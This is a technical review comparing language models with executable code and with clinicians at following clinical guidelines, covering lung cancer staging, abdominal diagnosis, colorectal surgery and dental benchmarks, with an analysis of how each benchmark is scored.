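MedDEx takes a patient through this chain in three steps. The model first reads the record and fills in a list of facts, each limited to a fixed set of values. For the stage, it extracts only the evidence, such as the tumour's diameter, and code works out T, N and M. A rule executor then runs the chain. Finally, the model receives the guideline text for the chosen scenario and writes the treatment plan.

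Surgeons had already removed the patient's 1.8 cm tumour, which carried a driver mutation in the EGFR gene. The cancer had not spread to distant parts of the body, so the first five lines did not apply and the sixth did. MedDEx recommended at least three years of osimertinib, a targeted drug, which matched the reference plan.

### Model and code on the same facts

In the key comparison, the model and the code each chose one of the nine scenarios from the same extracted facts and the correct stage. Lu and colleagues don't name the model used in this test, but the neighbouring experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A keyword program determined the reference scenario from the diagnosis line and treatments in each patient's reference plan.

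The team strengthened the model's prompt step by step. All figures are percentages of patients.

| Who chose the scenario | Right scenario | Right group | Right scenario, no distant spread | Right scenario, distant spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, list of scenarios only | 38.3 | 54.4 | 69.4 | 4.9 |
| + entry rules | 59.5 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 49.1 |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 58.3 | 94.2 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
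| + nine worked examples | 35.4 | 93.3 | 58.2 | 11.0 |
| + vote over five answers | 36.1 | 93.3 | 58.2 | 12.5 |
| + forced answer format, no reasoning | 12.0 | 51.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| Code | 79.9 | 94.2 | 73.5 | 86.8 |

The best prompt contained the rules but still scored 20.4 points below the code. With step-by-step reasoning, the model chose the right group of scenarios as often as the code did (94.2%). It usually found the right part of the guideline, but it confused closely related branches for 36% of patients, compared with 14% for the code. Such a mistake can still change the treatment, for example if the model recommends a first treatment to a patient whose cancer has already grown despite that treatment.

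Patients with distant spread, who made up about 48% of all patients judging by the overall scores, account for roughly 18 points of the code's 20.4-point lead. For the other patients, the model given only the list of scenarios came within about four points of the code.

The order of the rules may explain this. A patient with distant spread, a driver mutation and a cancer that progressed after treatment matches the first, second, fourth and fifth lines of the chain. The fifth line, read alone, covers every patient with distant spread. Code stops at the first match, whereas a model can pick any line that seems to fit. Lu and colleagues don't publish the prompt, so it is unclear whether they told the model to check the rules in order. If they didn't, one extra sentence in the prompt might have closed part of the gap.

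Adding the nine worked examples lowered the model's score on patients with distant spread from 52.1% to 11.0%, even though the executor had labelled all nine, so they showed the rules applied correctly. A small model may copy the answer of whichever example looks most like the patient. Voting over five answers added less than a point, which is expected if the model repeats the same mistake each time. With the forced format, the model scored about the same as random guessing among nine scenarios (11%).

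These scores measure agreement with the reference plans and not rule-following as such. The code follows its own rules perfectly but still disagreed with the reference for 20.1% of patients, because of a wrong fact, a flaw in the rules or an error in the reference. A direct test of rule-following would compare the model's choice with the code's choice for each patient. Lu and colleagues don't report this, but their totals set limits on it. With the entry rules in the prompt, the share of patients on whom model and code disagreed must lie between

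$$79.9 - 59.5 = 20.4\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad (100 - 79.9) + (100 - 59.5) = 60.6\%.$$

So even on the most favourable reading, the model departed from the code's rules for one patient in five.

### The same code with worse facts

The code scored 79.9% when it was given the correct stage, but when MedDEx had to work out the stage from the record, its agreement with the reference scenario was 67.0%. Lu and colleagues then left the executor unchanged and made its inputs worse one step at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B on the English records.

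| Inputs to the executor | Right scenario | Right group |
|---|---|---|
| Structured facts; code works out the stage | 67.0% | 78.9% |
| Without the stage calculator | 65.3% | 77.9% |
| Also without a separate call to the model for staging | 54.5% | 65.5% |
| Free-text patient profile and a stage predicted by the model | 24.7% | 59.6% |

The largest drop, nearly 30 points, came when the executor received free-text profiles instead of structured facts. A program can check whether a "driver mutation" field contains yes or no. In free text, it has to search for words, and "no EGFR mutation found" contains most of the same words as the opposite finding. With free-text profiles, the executor did worse than the model had done with good facts and only a list of scenario names.

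LCAgent, a system that Hao and colleagues built for LungCURE, shows the same weakness. It also uses code to choose the scenario, but from a patient profile that the model writes. When Lu and colleagues ran it with Llama-3.1-8B on the Chinese records, 13.7% of its recommended drugs were right, compared with 38.3% for MedAgents. In MedAgents, several copies of the model discuss the case and no code applies the rules.

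Even MedDEx read the stage poorly. With Qwen2.5-7B on the English records, it got T right for 52.5% of patients, N for 70.8% and M for 67.4%. If errors in the three codes were independent, all three would be right for

$$0.525 \times 0.708 \times 0.674 \approx 25\%$$

of patients, and the observed figure was 26.9%. When the model assigned the stage itself, it got all three codes right for only 8.1%.

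The scenario was right far more often than the exact stage because many staging errors don't affect the branch. The chain doesn't check T or N if the patient has distant spread or the tumour has already been removed. LCAgent overlooked the cancerous lymph node in the patient with the 1.8 cm tumour and still correctly recommended osimertinib. As in the COVID-19 tree, checking only the recommended drug can miss errors in reading the record.

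Missing facts raise a different problem. MedDEx lets the model record the driver mutation as unknown, but the published chain has no line for that answer. A patient with distant spread and no gene test on file would apparently fall through to the scenarios for patients without a driver mutation. The model that writes the plan can receive the unknown status, but only after the code has chosen which guideline text to show it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the system with its default values, not with stricter checks that could make it stop. LCAgent handles missing facts more carefully because it must warn the doctor about any critical ones before it recommends anything.

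*Unknown is not normal* (2026), a study of clinical risk scores, divides the work in the same way. Its title is an apt warning against treating unknown values as normal.

### How much of the difference reaches the treatment plan

The final plans got only somewhat worse when more of the chosen scenarios were wrong. When the model chose from the bare list instead of the code, the share of right scenarios fell from 79.9% to 38.3%. The plans' agreement with the reference plans, as scored by another language model, fell from 65.5 to 60.8 out of 100, and the share of recommended drugs that were right fell from 73.9% to 65.2%.

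Neighbouring scenarios often lead to some of the same drugs, and the judge gives credit for partly similar plans. The model that writes the plan also receives the patient's facts again, so it may correct for a poor choice of scenario. The drug matters more to a patient than the name of the scenario, so the 42-point gap overstates the clinical benefit of the code.

The length of the guideline text mattered more. When Lu and colleagues gave the model all nine guidelines instead of the one for the chosen scenario, plan agreement fell by 15.7 points. Much of the benefit of using code to route a patient may therefore come from keeping irrelevant text out of the final prompt. Any reasonably accurate way of choosing the scenario could provide some of that benefit.

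On the multiple-choice questions of *MedGUIDE*, code made hardly any difference. With Qwen3-8B, MedDEx scored 69.70% and the best alternative 69.36%, a difference of about 26 of the 7,747 questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, MedDEx led by 0.31 points. Lu and colleagues explain that several answers may remain open after the executor has run, and the model then has to choose among them.

MedDEx used far fewer model calls than MedAgents, 2 per question against nearly 21. But an ordinary prompt needed only one call and scored 68.77% with Qwen3-8B. On this benchmark, a team would have little reason to build an executor for accuracy alone, although it might want one to keep a record of each decision.

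### One model, two very different scores

MedDEx did far better on MEGA-CDP, the benchmark of clinical decision pathways. With Qwen3-8B, its conclusions scored 96.3, compared with 83.2 for the same model with a single prompt. In the benchmark's paper, however, Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 60.9% for Qwen3-8B. Both teams used the same 7,458 test cases, so the 22-point difference between 83.2 and 60.9 must come from how they ran or scored the test.

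One likely cause is the difference in input. Chen and colleagues gave the model the full guideline text and warned it in the prompt about wrong heading levels, duplicated text and table fragments left by the conversion from PDF. Lu and colleagues built their executor from the decision trees released with the benchmark. They state that every method received the same source knowledge, so the single prompt probably contained the tree, with each condition already picked out and put in order. Following such a tree is much easier than finding the relevant rules in a long document.

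Scoring could account for the difference even without a change in the input. The benchmark's judge rates each conclusion from 1 (contradictory or unrelated) to 5 (the same clinical meaning). Lu and colleagues average these ratings and convert them to a scale from 0 to 100, so a partly right conclusion earns partial credit. Chen and colleagues report accuracy but don't explain how they convert the ratings. Suppose that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 100, and that 100 conclusions receive these ratings:

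| Rating | Conclusions | Credit for each | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 100 | 6,100 |
| 4 | 20 | 75 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 14 | 50 | 700 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In this invented distribution, the average score is 83 but only 61% of the conclusions fully match the reference, so the same answers could produce both published figures. This doesn't prove that scoring caused the gap between them, but it shows why 83.2 can't be read as the share of patients the model got right.

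The choice of judge may add to the difference. Chen and colleagues also measured how closely Qwen3-8B's stated steps matched the reference path, using a method that depends less on the order of the steps. Converted to a similarity, the result was 63.1 with GPT-5.4 Mini as the judge and 74.3 with Qwen3-8B. Lu and colleagues report 77.6 and don't name their judge.

The comparison within Lu and colleagues' experiment is sounder, because both methods used the same cases and scoring. The executor raised the score by 13 points for Qwen3-8B and by 18 for Llama-3.1-8B. But as in the COVID-19 test, the rules, cases and reference answers all came from the same trees, so the scores would not reveal a mistake in the trees.

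### Would a stronger model need the code?

Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models this small are useful in practice because a hospital can run them on its own computers without sending records elsewhere. But they are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which might well apply nine short rules in order without a mistake.

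Model size matters a lot for reading the records in LungCURE. On the English version, Lu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, when prompted directly, gave the exact stage for 2.2% of patients. Hao and colleagues report 58.9% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, 35.4% for GPT-5.2 and 28.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison is rough because Lu and colleagues used text records for all 1,000 patients, while Hao and colleagues used images of the records and probably about 96 patients, since most of their staging scores are multiples of 1/96.

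The same study gives some indirect evidence that code still helps larger models. With LCAgent, GPT-5.2's exact staging rose from 35.4% to 50.0% on the English records and from 36.5% to 47.9% on the Chinese ones. But LCAgent also splits the reading of the record between several calls and adds guideline text, so the gain can't be attributed to the code alone. For treatment with the correct stage supplied, GPT-5.2's plan agreement rose with LCAgent from 35.0 to 56.9 in Chinese but fell from 37.5 to 23.8 in English. Hao and colleagues describe LCAgent's improvements as consistent and don't explain the fall.

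Medical calculators offer another indirect comparison between model and code. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) examines a test in which models read a case and compute one of 55 clinical scores. The best result from direct prompting on a public leaderboard was 34.8%, while specialised approaches, including Claude Opus 4.5 able to run code, reached 61% to 74%. But the test doesn't supply the formulas, so a model can fail because it can't reproduce one. The paper argues for providing them and testing whether the model extracts the right values and picks the right calculator. That would also make the comparison fairer.

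The RoB 2 test comes closer to the experiment with identical facts, and it used stronger models. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest domain, code beat the model's own ratings by 12 points. That gap is smaller than the 20-point gap in the lung cancer test, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the difference to the models.

The lung cancer references may also give the code an advantage. Lu and colleagues describe them as plans written by the treating doctors, but according to Hao and colleagues, senior clinicians wrote them for the benchmark, working from structured facts such as the stage and the driver mutation and strictly following the American and Chinese guidelines. If Hao and colleagues are right, the plans and the executor's rules share a source, and the comparison favors the kind of reasoning that the code performs. The references would then be suitable for testing guideline-following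 but less informative about how doctors treat patients. Neither team had independent doctors assign the nine scenarios.

Stronger models also contributed to the code's success. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the executable rules, which Lu and colleagues reviewed, tested and fixed before the evaluation. This arrangement is sensible because a hospital pays for an expensive model once, people check its work, and a cheap model handles each patient. But the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-6-Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would have chosen the scenarios directly. Running them on the same extracted facts would be a simple and useful addition.

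### Training a model on executable guidelines

In MedGuideX, published in May 2026, Shen and colleagues used code during training rather than in patient care. They turned their decision trees into 2,793 Python functions, each of which takes patient facts and returns a recommendation. They used these functions to label practice cases for Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model.

Some of these cases ask what the guideline recommends for a patient. Others change one fact and ask how the recommendation changes. The ankle tree can illustrate the second kind. The model learns that a 71-year-old with no past ulcer was given ibuprofen plus a stomach-protecting drug, but it doesn't see the kidney result. It then has to answer what the recommendation would be if the patient were 50:

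1. It infers the hidden fact. The eGFR must have been at least 30, or the recommendation would have been paracetamol.
2. It changes the age to 50 and leaves everything else alone.
3. It runs the rules again and gets ibuprofen without the stomach-protecting drug.

A model that has memorised only "older patient, ibuprofen plus protection" can't answer this reliably, so such cases make it more likely to learn the condition behind the recommendation. However, Shen and colleagues discarded the 788 of 7,993 cases in which the change didn't alter the answer. In the ankle tree, for example, changing the age of a patient with a past ulcer doesn't change the recommendation. A model trained without cases like this could learn that every change in a question calls for a new answer.

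Training had two stages. The model first imitated worked solutions to 4,963 ordinary cases and a similar number of changed ones. It then produced its own answers to the ordinary cases and received a reward when its final answer matched the function's output. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

| Test | Task | Qwen3.5-9B | MedGuideX-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning | Diagnose a patient from a published case report | 32.7% | 41.4% |
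| MedQA | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| MIMIC-CDM-FI | Identify one of four acute abdominal conditions | 81.6% | 85.2% |
| ER-Reason | Diagnose an emergency patient | 25.7% | 28.7% |
| Average | | 53.3% | 58.8% |

The gains were broad. On MedCaseReasoning, the trained model corrected 133 of the original model's wrong answers but missed 55 questions the original had answered correctly. Shen and colleagues chose the final training recipe by comparing results on MedCaseReasoning and MedQA, the two tests with the largest gains, so the gains on those tests may be somewhat inflated.

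None of the four tests measures whether a model follows a decision tree. They include no guideline or set sequence of questions, and three require only a diagnosis. A model can do well by knowing more medicine or reasoning more carefully about symptoms. GPT-5.0 averaged 65.3% without any of this training, which suggests the tests mostly measure general medical ability.

The physicians' ratings don't show whether the explanations followed a guideline's path either. Two physicians compared explanations by MedGuideX and GPT-5.0 for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, judging whether each explanation was sound, complete, clear and faithful to the case. They preferred MedGuideX in 93 judgements and GPT-5.0 in 28, and saw no difference in 39.

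Shen and colleagues already have what they need for a direct test. They could keep some patients out of training, run the relevant function on each, and compare its recommendation and path with the model's. Cases that change one fact would be especially useful, provided some of the changes shouldn't affect the answer. Keeping whole guidelines out of training would also show whether the model had learned a general skill or only the rules it was trained on.

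Even if such a test went well, a trained model would be harder to update than an explicit tree. Training MedGuideX-9B took about 49 hours on eight GPUs, and a change to a guideline could require training it again.

### CPGPrompt as a baseline

Shen and colleagues also tested a version of CPGPrompt, the stepwise system for headache, back pain and prostate cancer. It averaged 40.2%, 13 points below the untrained Qwen3.5-9B. On MedCaseReasoning it scored 14.2%, less than half the untrained model's score.

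The baseline shares little with Deng and colleagues' method beyond the use of a tree. Deng and colleagues prepared and corrected their trees in advance. In the baseline, a search program picked three recommendations for each test question by matching words. Qwen3.5-9B then built a small tree from them, and a program ran that tree, which nobody had checked, to get the answer.

The search must often have failed to find a suitable guideline, because the tests include topics that the collection may not cover. For example, one MedCaseReasoning patient has fluid under the retina of one eye, and the correct answer is an eye disease. A tree made from loosely related advice on treatment or screening may have no leaf with that diagnosis, even if the model answers every question in the tree correctly.

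The drop more likely came from making the model build a tree and then accepting whatever answer the tree produced than from irrelevant text alone. When Shen and colleagues only added three retrieved guideline passages to the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B's average rose slightly, to 54.1%. The 40.2% result is therefore evidence against letting a small model improvise a tree for each patient. None of the four tests involved stepwise routing through a checked tree for the right guideline, so the result isn't evidence against that approach.

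## Tests on real patient records and against clinicians

One of the four tests Shen and colleagues used for MedGuideX consists of real emergency admissions to a Boston hospital. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) prepared these cases for *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* to test whether a model could work from a patient's first complaint to a treatment plan while following clinical guidelines.

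### What a hospital record adds

Patient records contain more irrelevant detail than vignettes, because hospital staff write them for many purposes, while a vignette's writer chooses mostly facts that matter to the case. The 2,400 patients in the Boston set have 138,788 laboratory results, about 58 each, but answering a node such as "eGFR below 30?" requires only one. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* describes real test results and radiology reports as "multimodal, fragmented, and unordered".

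Entries in a patient's record can also suggest different diagnoses. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with abdominal pain whose history listed a recent operation to remove the gallbladder because of cholecystitis, or gallbladder inflammation. The paper's system first gave cholecystitis a probability of 0.89, although the gallbladder was gone. The real cause was a blood clot in the lung, whose probability rose from 0.05 to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and to 0.96 after a chest scan. A decision tree run before and after the chest scan could reach two different leaves, each correct for the facts available at the time.

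Some facts are missing from the records. The record contained a report for 72% of the same system's requests for a CT scan and 15% of its requests for an MRI.

Researchers remove much of this mess before testing. Hager and colleagues left out patients with no physical examination, laboratory tests or abdominal imaging on file, and kept only the first result of any repeated blood test. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, dropped 26 of 600 cases because two doctors agreed that the data did not allow a diagnosis. LungCURE combined each patient's reports into one document. This cleaning makes scoring possible, but it also removes the patients for whom a careful system should stop or ask.

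### Four abdominal diseases in 2024

Of the Boston patients, 957 had appendicitis, 648 had cholecystitis, 538 had pancreatitis and 257 had diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. The model received each patient's history and had to request any other information. The rules for using the data barred Hager and colleagues from sending it to companies such as OpenAI, so they tested open models from the Llama 2 family.

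| | Llama 2 Chat | OASST | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, all information supplied | 58.8 | 67.8 | 65.1 |
| Right diagnosis, model gathers the information | 45.5 | 54.9 | 53.9 |
| Physical examination requested first | 97.1 | 79.8 | 53.1 |
| Low laboratory results recognised as low | 26.5 | 70.2 | 45.8 |
| High laboratory results recognised as high | 50.1 | 77.2 | 24.1 |

On 80 of the cases with all information supplied, hospital doctors from Germany averaged 87.5% and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models scored 16 to 25 percentage points below the doctors' average.

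The last two rows matter most for decision trees. The prompt gave each result with its normal range, and the model only had to say whether the result was below, within or above it. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but Llama 2 Chat did worse than that on low results, and WizardLM did worse on high ones. Such a model could not run the COVID-19 tree safely with any prompt or routing, because several of the tree's nodes require this kind of comparison.

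The models also fell short on treatment. All three often left out antibiotics for appendicitis and rarely recommended bowel surgery for diverticulitis with a perforated colon, although Llama 2 Chat recommended removing the appendix for 97.5% of the 603 patients who had the operation and whose appendicitis it had recognised. Hager and colleagues scored a treatment only if the patient had received it, so recommending needless treatments did not lower a model's score. They also do not describe giving the models the guidelines. The low adherence therefore reflects what the models had learned in training, as in CPGBench, rather than how well they follow a rule they are given.

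Hager and colleagues also tested the effect of information order, which bears more directly on encoded guidelines. They gave the models the same examination, laboratory and imaging results in every possible order. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by up to 18.0 points, while the largest changes for OASST and WizardLM were 7.9 and 5.4. The best order differed by disease, so choosing a single order would not fix the problem. Extra information could also lower accuracy. Llama 2 Chat recognised pancreatitis 21.6 points more often from the history and laboratory results alone than from the full file. BDT would not remove this weakness, since it puts the whole patient description into every answering call. A rule executor would also be affected if the order changed which facts the model extracted.

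### Newer models on patients from the same hospital

Shen and colleagues came closest to a rerun. Before they trained it, their starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, got 81.6% right with all information supplied, although it is far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter models of 2024. Some later scores can't be compared this way. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), for instance, lists the four diseases in the prompt and asks the model to pick one, which is much easier than naming the disease unaided.

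Ferber and colleagues built MIRA, an agent that questions a simulated patient and orders tests and treatments in a mock hospital record system. They adapted the 2024 method to draw 574 patients across eight diseases from the same database. MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of them correctly. On 311 patients whom four board-certified doctors also assessed, MIRA scored 87.8% and the doctors scored 78.1%.

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues adapted MIRA to run on a hospital's own servers in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (2026). Bao and colleagues ran this version, MIRA-v2, with three language models on 546 admissions and compared it with their own system, Decision2Care. In Decision2Care, a model gives a probability for every option, and a program applies fixed rules to those probabilities, such as ordering a test once its probability reaches 0.5. The table gives diagnostic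 accuracy in per cent for the four diseases from 2024. The last three columns are for MIRA-v2.

| Disease (patients) | Decision2Care | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis (148) | 99.9 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| Cholecystitis (129) | 77.7 | 81.2 | 85.7 | 91.0 |
| Diverticulitis (54) | 88.1 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 95.6 |
| Pancreatitis (52) | 91.5 | 94.2 | 98.5 | 98.1 |

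In 2024 the best of the three models scored 82.0% on appendicitis, and OASST scored 44.1% on pancreatitis. The patient samples are not identical, but sampling can't explain a gap this wide.

Models also seem to have become less sensitive to how information is presented. Bao and colleagues reordered the options, reworded the questions and changed the format of the record in 14 variants, and Decision2Care's accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.3 points. This is a milder test than shuffling the results, and they did not repeat it with the MIRA-v2 models.

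They measured guideline adherence again in two ways, using only patients whom every system had diagnosed correctly. First, they extended the 2024 list of indicated treatments and counted how many of the 1,024 indicated treatments each system ordered. Second, they had Claude Opus 5.5 judge the drug orders for 355 patients against guideline texts and summaries.

| | Indicated treatments ordered | Drug decisions judged adherent |
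|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 97.0% | 88.2% |
| MIRA-v2, Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 79.7% |
| MIRA-v2, GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 65.6% |
| MIRA-v2, GLM-5 | 81.5% | 58.7% |
| Hospital's documented first-day care | – | 81.4% |

GLM-5 came close to Claude Sonnet 5 in diagnosis but scored 21 points lower on drug decisions, so a good diagnostic score is weak evidence that a model follows guidelines.

The list of treatments departs from American surgical guidance in one place. It includes antibiotics as a required treatment for every patient with diverticulitis, although the guidance allows doctors to withhold them in selected uncomplicated cases. Bao and colleagues knew this but kept the item so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. A system that correctly withheld antibiotics would therefore lose a point, much as an up-to-date model would on the COVID-19 test.

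Neither MIRA nor Decision2Care runs an encoded guideline. Decision2Care's program controls the steps, but the model decides from its training whether a drug is indicated. The program records each decision, so a reviewer can follow them as they would in a log of a decision tree. For example, the record for a patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor shows that the system first chose ceftriaxone and then cefazolin. Its allergy check flagged both, and it finally chose metronidazole with ciprofloxacin.

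In a separate experiment, MIRA had to decide whether 80 constructed patients with pneumonia or a clot in the lung needed admission. The reference answers came from the short point scores doctors use for this decision. MIRA received only the underlying facts, from which a few lines of code could have computed the scores. It admitted all 38 patients who needed admission, but also 3 of the 22 pneumonia patients and 6 of the 20 clot patients who could have gone home. This caution resembles CPGPrompt's over-referral.

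### How often doctors follow the rule

The Boston doctors scored 81.4%, which makes it unclear what score a model should have to reach. A study of early bowel cancer uses a simpler guideline, with only one decision. After a doctor removes the tumour through an endoscope, a pathologist examines it, and the patient needs further surgery only if the pathologist's report contains high-risk features.

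Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Guideline adherence in surgical decisions for T1 colorectal cancer after endoscopic resection*, collected pathology reports on 202 patients from three hospitals. They used two reports as worked examples in the prompt and tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and 29 clinicians on the other 200. The prompt also gave the model a role and the guideline. The researchers describe no tree or separate program, so the models applied a very short rule from a single prompt.

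Both models were significantly more accurate than the clinicians as a group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. The article shows the accuracy scores only in a chart and does not state the size of the difference in its text. The comparison may also have favored the models, which were given the guideline. The clinicians received the reports as a questionnaire, and the article does not mention giving them the guideline, so they may have answered from memory.

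The study's best-known figure, 72.5%, concerns something else: the share of patients whose actual care matched the guideline. It was 81.6% when the guideline advised against further surgery and 65.5% when it advised surgery. These percentages correspond to the following numbers of patients:

| Guideline's advice | Care matched | Care differed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further surgery | 71 | 16 | 87 |
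| Further surgery | 74 | 39 | 113 |
| All patients | 145 | 55 | 200 |

Most departures from the guideline involved patients who did not have the surgery it recommended, 39 in all. Zeng, Cao and colleagues point out that patients may refuse surgery, be unable to afford it or be too anxious, but they do not count these cases. If all 39 declined surgery that their doctors had recommended, the doctors' advice matched the guideline for 184 of 200 patients, or 92%. Between 1.5% and 2.0% of patients die after this kind of operation, so declining it isn't obviously a mistake. The 16 operations that the guideline advised against are harder to defend, though some of those patients may have asked for surgery.

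It would therefore be wrong to call the difference between a model's test score and the 72.5% an improvement in care, because patients can refuse recommended treatment and a test on pathology reports doesn't include those refusals.

The right comparison depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model executes a rule, the natural comparison is with software that executes rules, and doing better than busy doctors is an easy standard to meet. To show that patients would be better off, a study should compare the model with doctors who have the same guideline available, and independent reviewers should decide which departures from the guideline were justified.

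Counting agreement with doctors would not reliably measure adherence either. Decision2Care's orders and the hospital's own both scored above 80% for adherence, yet the F-score between the drug classes they chose was 0.40. Counting enoxaparin and heparin, two drugs that prevent blood clots, as one class raised it to 0.51. Guidelines often allow several choices, so two doctors who follow the same guideline may prescribe quite differently.

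Tests in a simulation can also make doctors look worse than they are. Ferber and colleagues report that MIRA's adherence was 35 points above that of the board-certified doctors. But those doctors requested only 28.3% of the blood tests that the hospital had run on the same patients. The simulation offered no ready-made panels, so users had to pick tests one by one from a list of 246, which is more tedious for a person than for a program.

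### Kenyan clinicians and five models

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 clinical scenarios, sampled from thousands written by nurses in three Kenyan counties. A group of 51 medical graduates, more than half with under a year of experience, wrote advice for the nurse in each scenario, and so did GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and o3. Six family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

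| | Clinicians | Models (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Few critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Little unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The gap is large, but the clinicians and the models had different tasks. The clinicians had to advise a nurse as they would at work, and could reasonably leave out what any nurse knows. The models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and to draw on local guidelines. The clinicians wrote their answers by hand, with a median length of 100 words. The models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015 words, which left far more room to mention every precaution and probably also let the raters recognize which answers came from a machine.

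The raters often disagreed. Their weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the clinicians' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. The researchers discarded 231 of the clinicians' poor or incomplete answers before drawing the sample, which favoured the clinicians.

No model received a guideline, and a physician judged "alignment with guidelines" by overall impression, without comparing the answers to a prescribed path. The study is decent evidence that these models write fuller advice than inexperienced doctors do in 10 to 15 minutes, but it is little evidence of whether they would follow the correct branch of a decision tree.

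### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) tested four models on individual branches of a dental guideline. Vital pulp therapy keeps the living tissue inside a damaged tooth, whereas root canal treatment removes it. The researchers turned the guideline into 26 yes/no questions and put them to the models over three days, without showing them the guideline. In half of the runs, the prompt began by telling the model that it was an experienced endodontist, a dentist who specialises in this tissue.

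Accuracy ranged from 91.0% to 97.4%. The published error rates for the runs with the endodontist prompt correspond to these counts, from nine sessions each:

| Model | Wrong "yes" (of 126) | Wrong "no" (of 108) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0 | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 11 | 94.4% |

The two models are about two points apart in accuracy, but all of DeepSeek-V3's errors were wrong approvals and most of Gemini's were wrong refusals. A wrong approval might mean trying to save tissue that has already died, while a wrong refusal might send a patient for an unnecessary root canal. GPT-5 made even more wrong approvals, with 20 in total.

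The harm from a wrong answer in a decision tree depends on what that answer leads to. A model that answers "yes" too often would refer too many patients in a chain like CPGPrompt's. The same bias at the COVID-19 tree's question about conflicting drugs would deny Paxlovid to people who could take it. A hospital could measure whether a model wrongly answers "yes" or "no" more often at each node, and word the questions so that the more likely error is the less harmful one.

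The dental results are too limited to label any model as generally permissive or cautious. Each question appeared nine times, so Gemini's 11 wrong refusals could come from two questions. Without the endodontist prompt, Gemini made 4 wrong refusals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Trials and tools in clinics

The stronger evidence from working clinics comes from guideline software that doesn't use a language model. Van Kruijsdijk, Pieters and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology*, cite a Chinese trial that randomly assigned groups of patients to doctors with or without a decision-support system for high blood pressure. The system gave advice on each patient in real time, and adherence to the recommended treatment rose by 15.2%. In a Danish trial, digital letters urged patients with kidney disease and their family doctors to start recommended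 drugs. The letters arrived outside the record system and had no effect on prescribing. These results suggest that correct advice has little effect if it reaches doctors at the wrong moment.

Van Kruijsdijk and colleagues found that most studies of language models relied on simulated vignettes, and that none compared a model with established rule-based software. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* (Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model decision support as being in early pilots, with few randomised trials, and argues against routine use without a clinician's supervision. Even so, 66% of physicians in an American Medical Association survey cited by van Kruijsdijk and colleagues reported using AI tools regularly.

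Some clinicians already work with language-model tools. Ferber and colleagues mention an assistant from OpenAI and Penda Health, a primary-care provider, that offers suggestions during ordinary consultations but takes no action itself. Mwaniki and colleagues cite randomised evaluations in routine care in which language-model support measurably improved clinicians' decisions. Neither team describes a tool that applies an encoded guideline, so we can't tell from these results what a tree or a rule executor would add. A trial could test this by randomising clinics between two versions of the same rules, one that uses only structured fields and one in which a language model also reads the notes. Researchers would need to record why doctors overrode the advice, so that patients who declined an operation aren't counted as failures.
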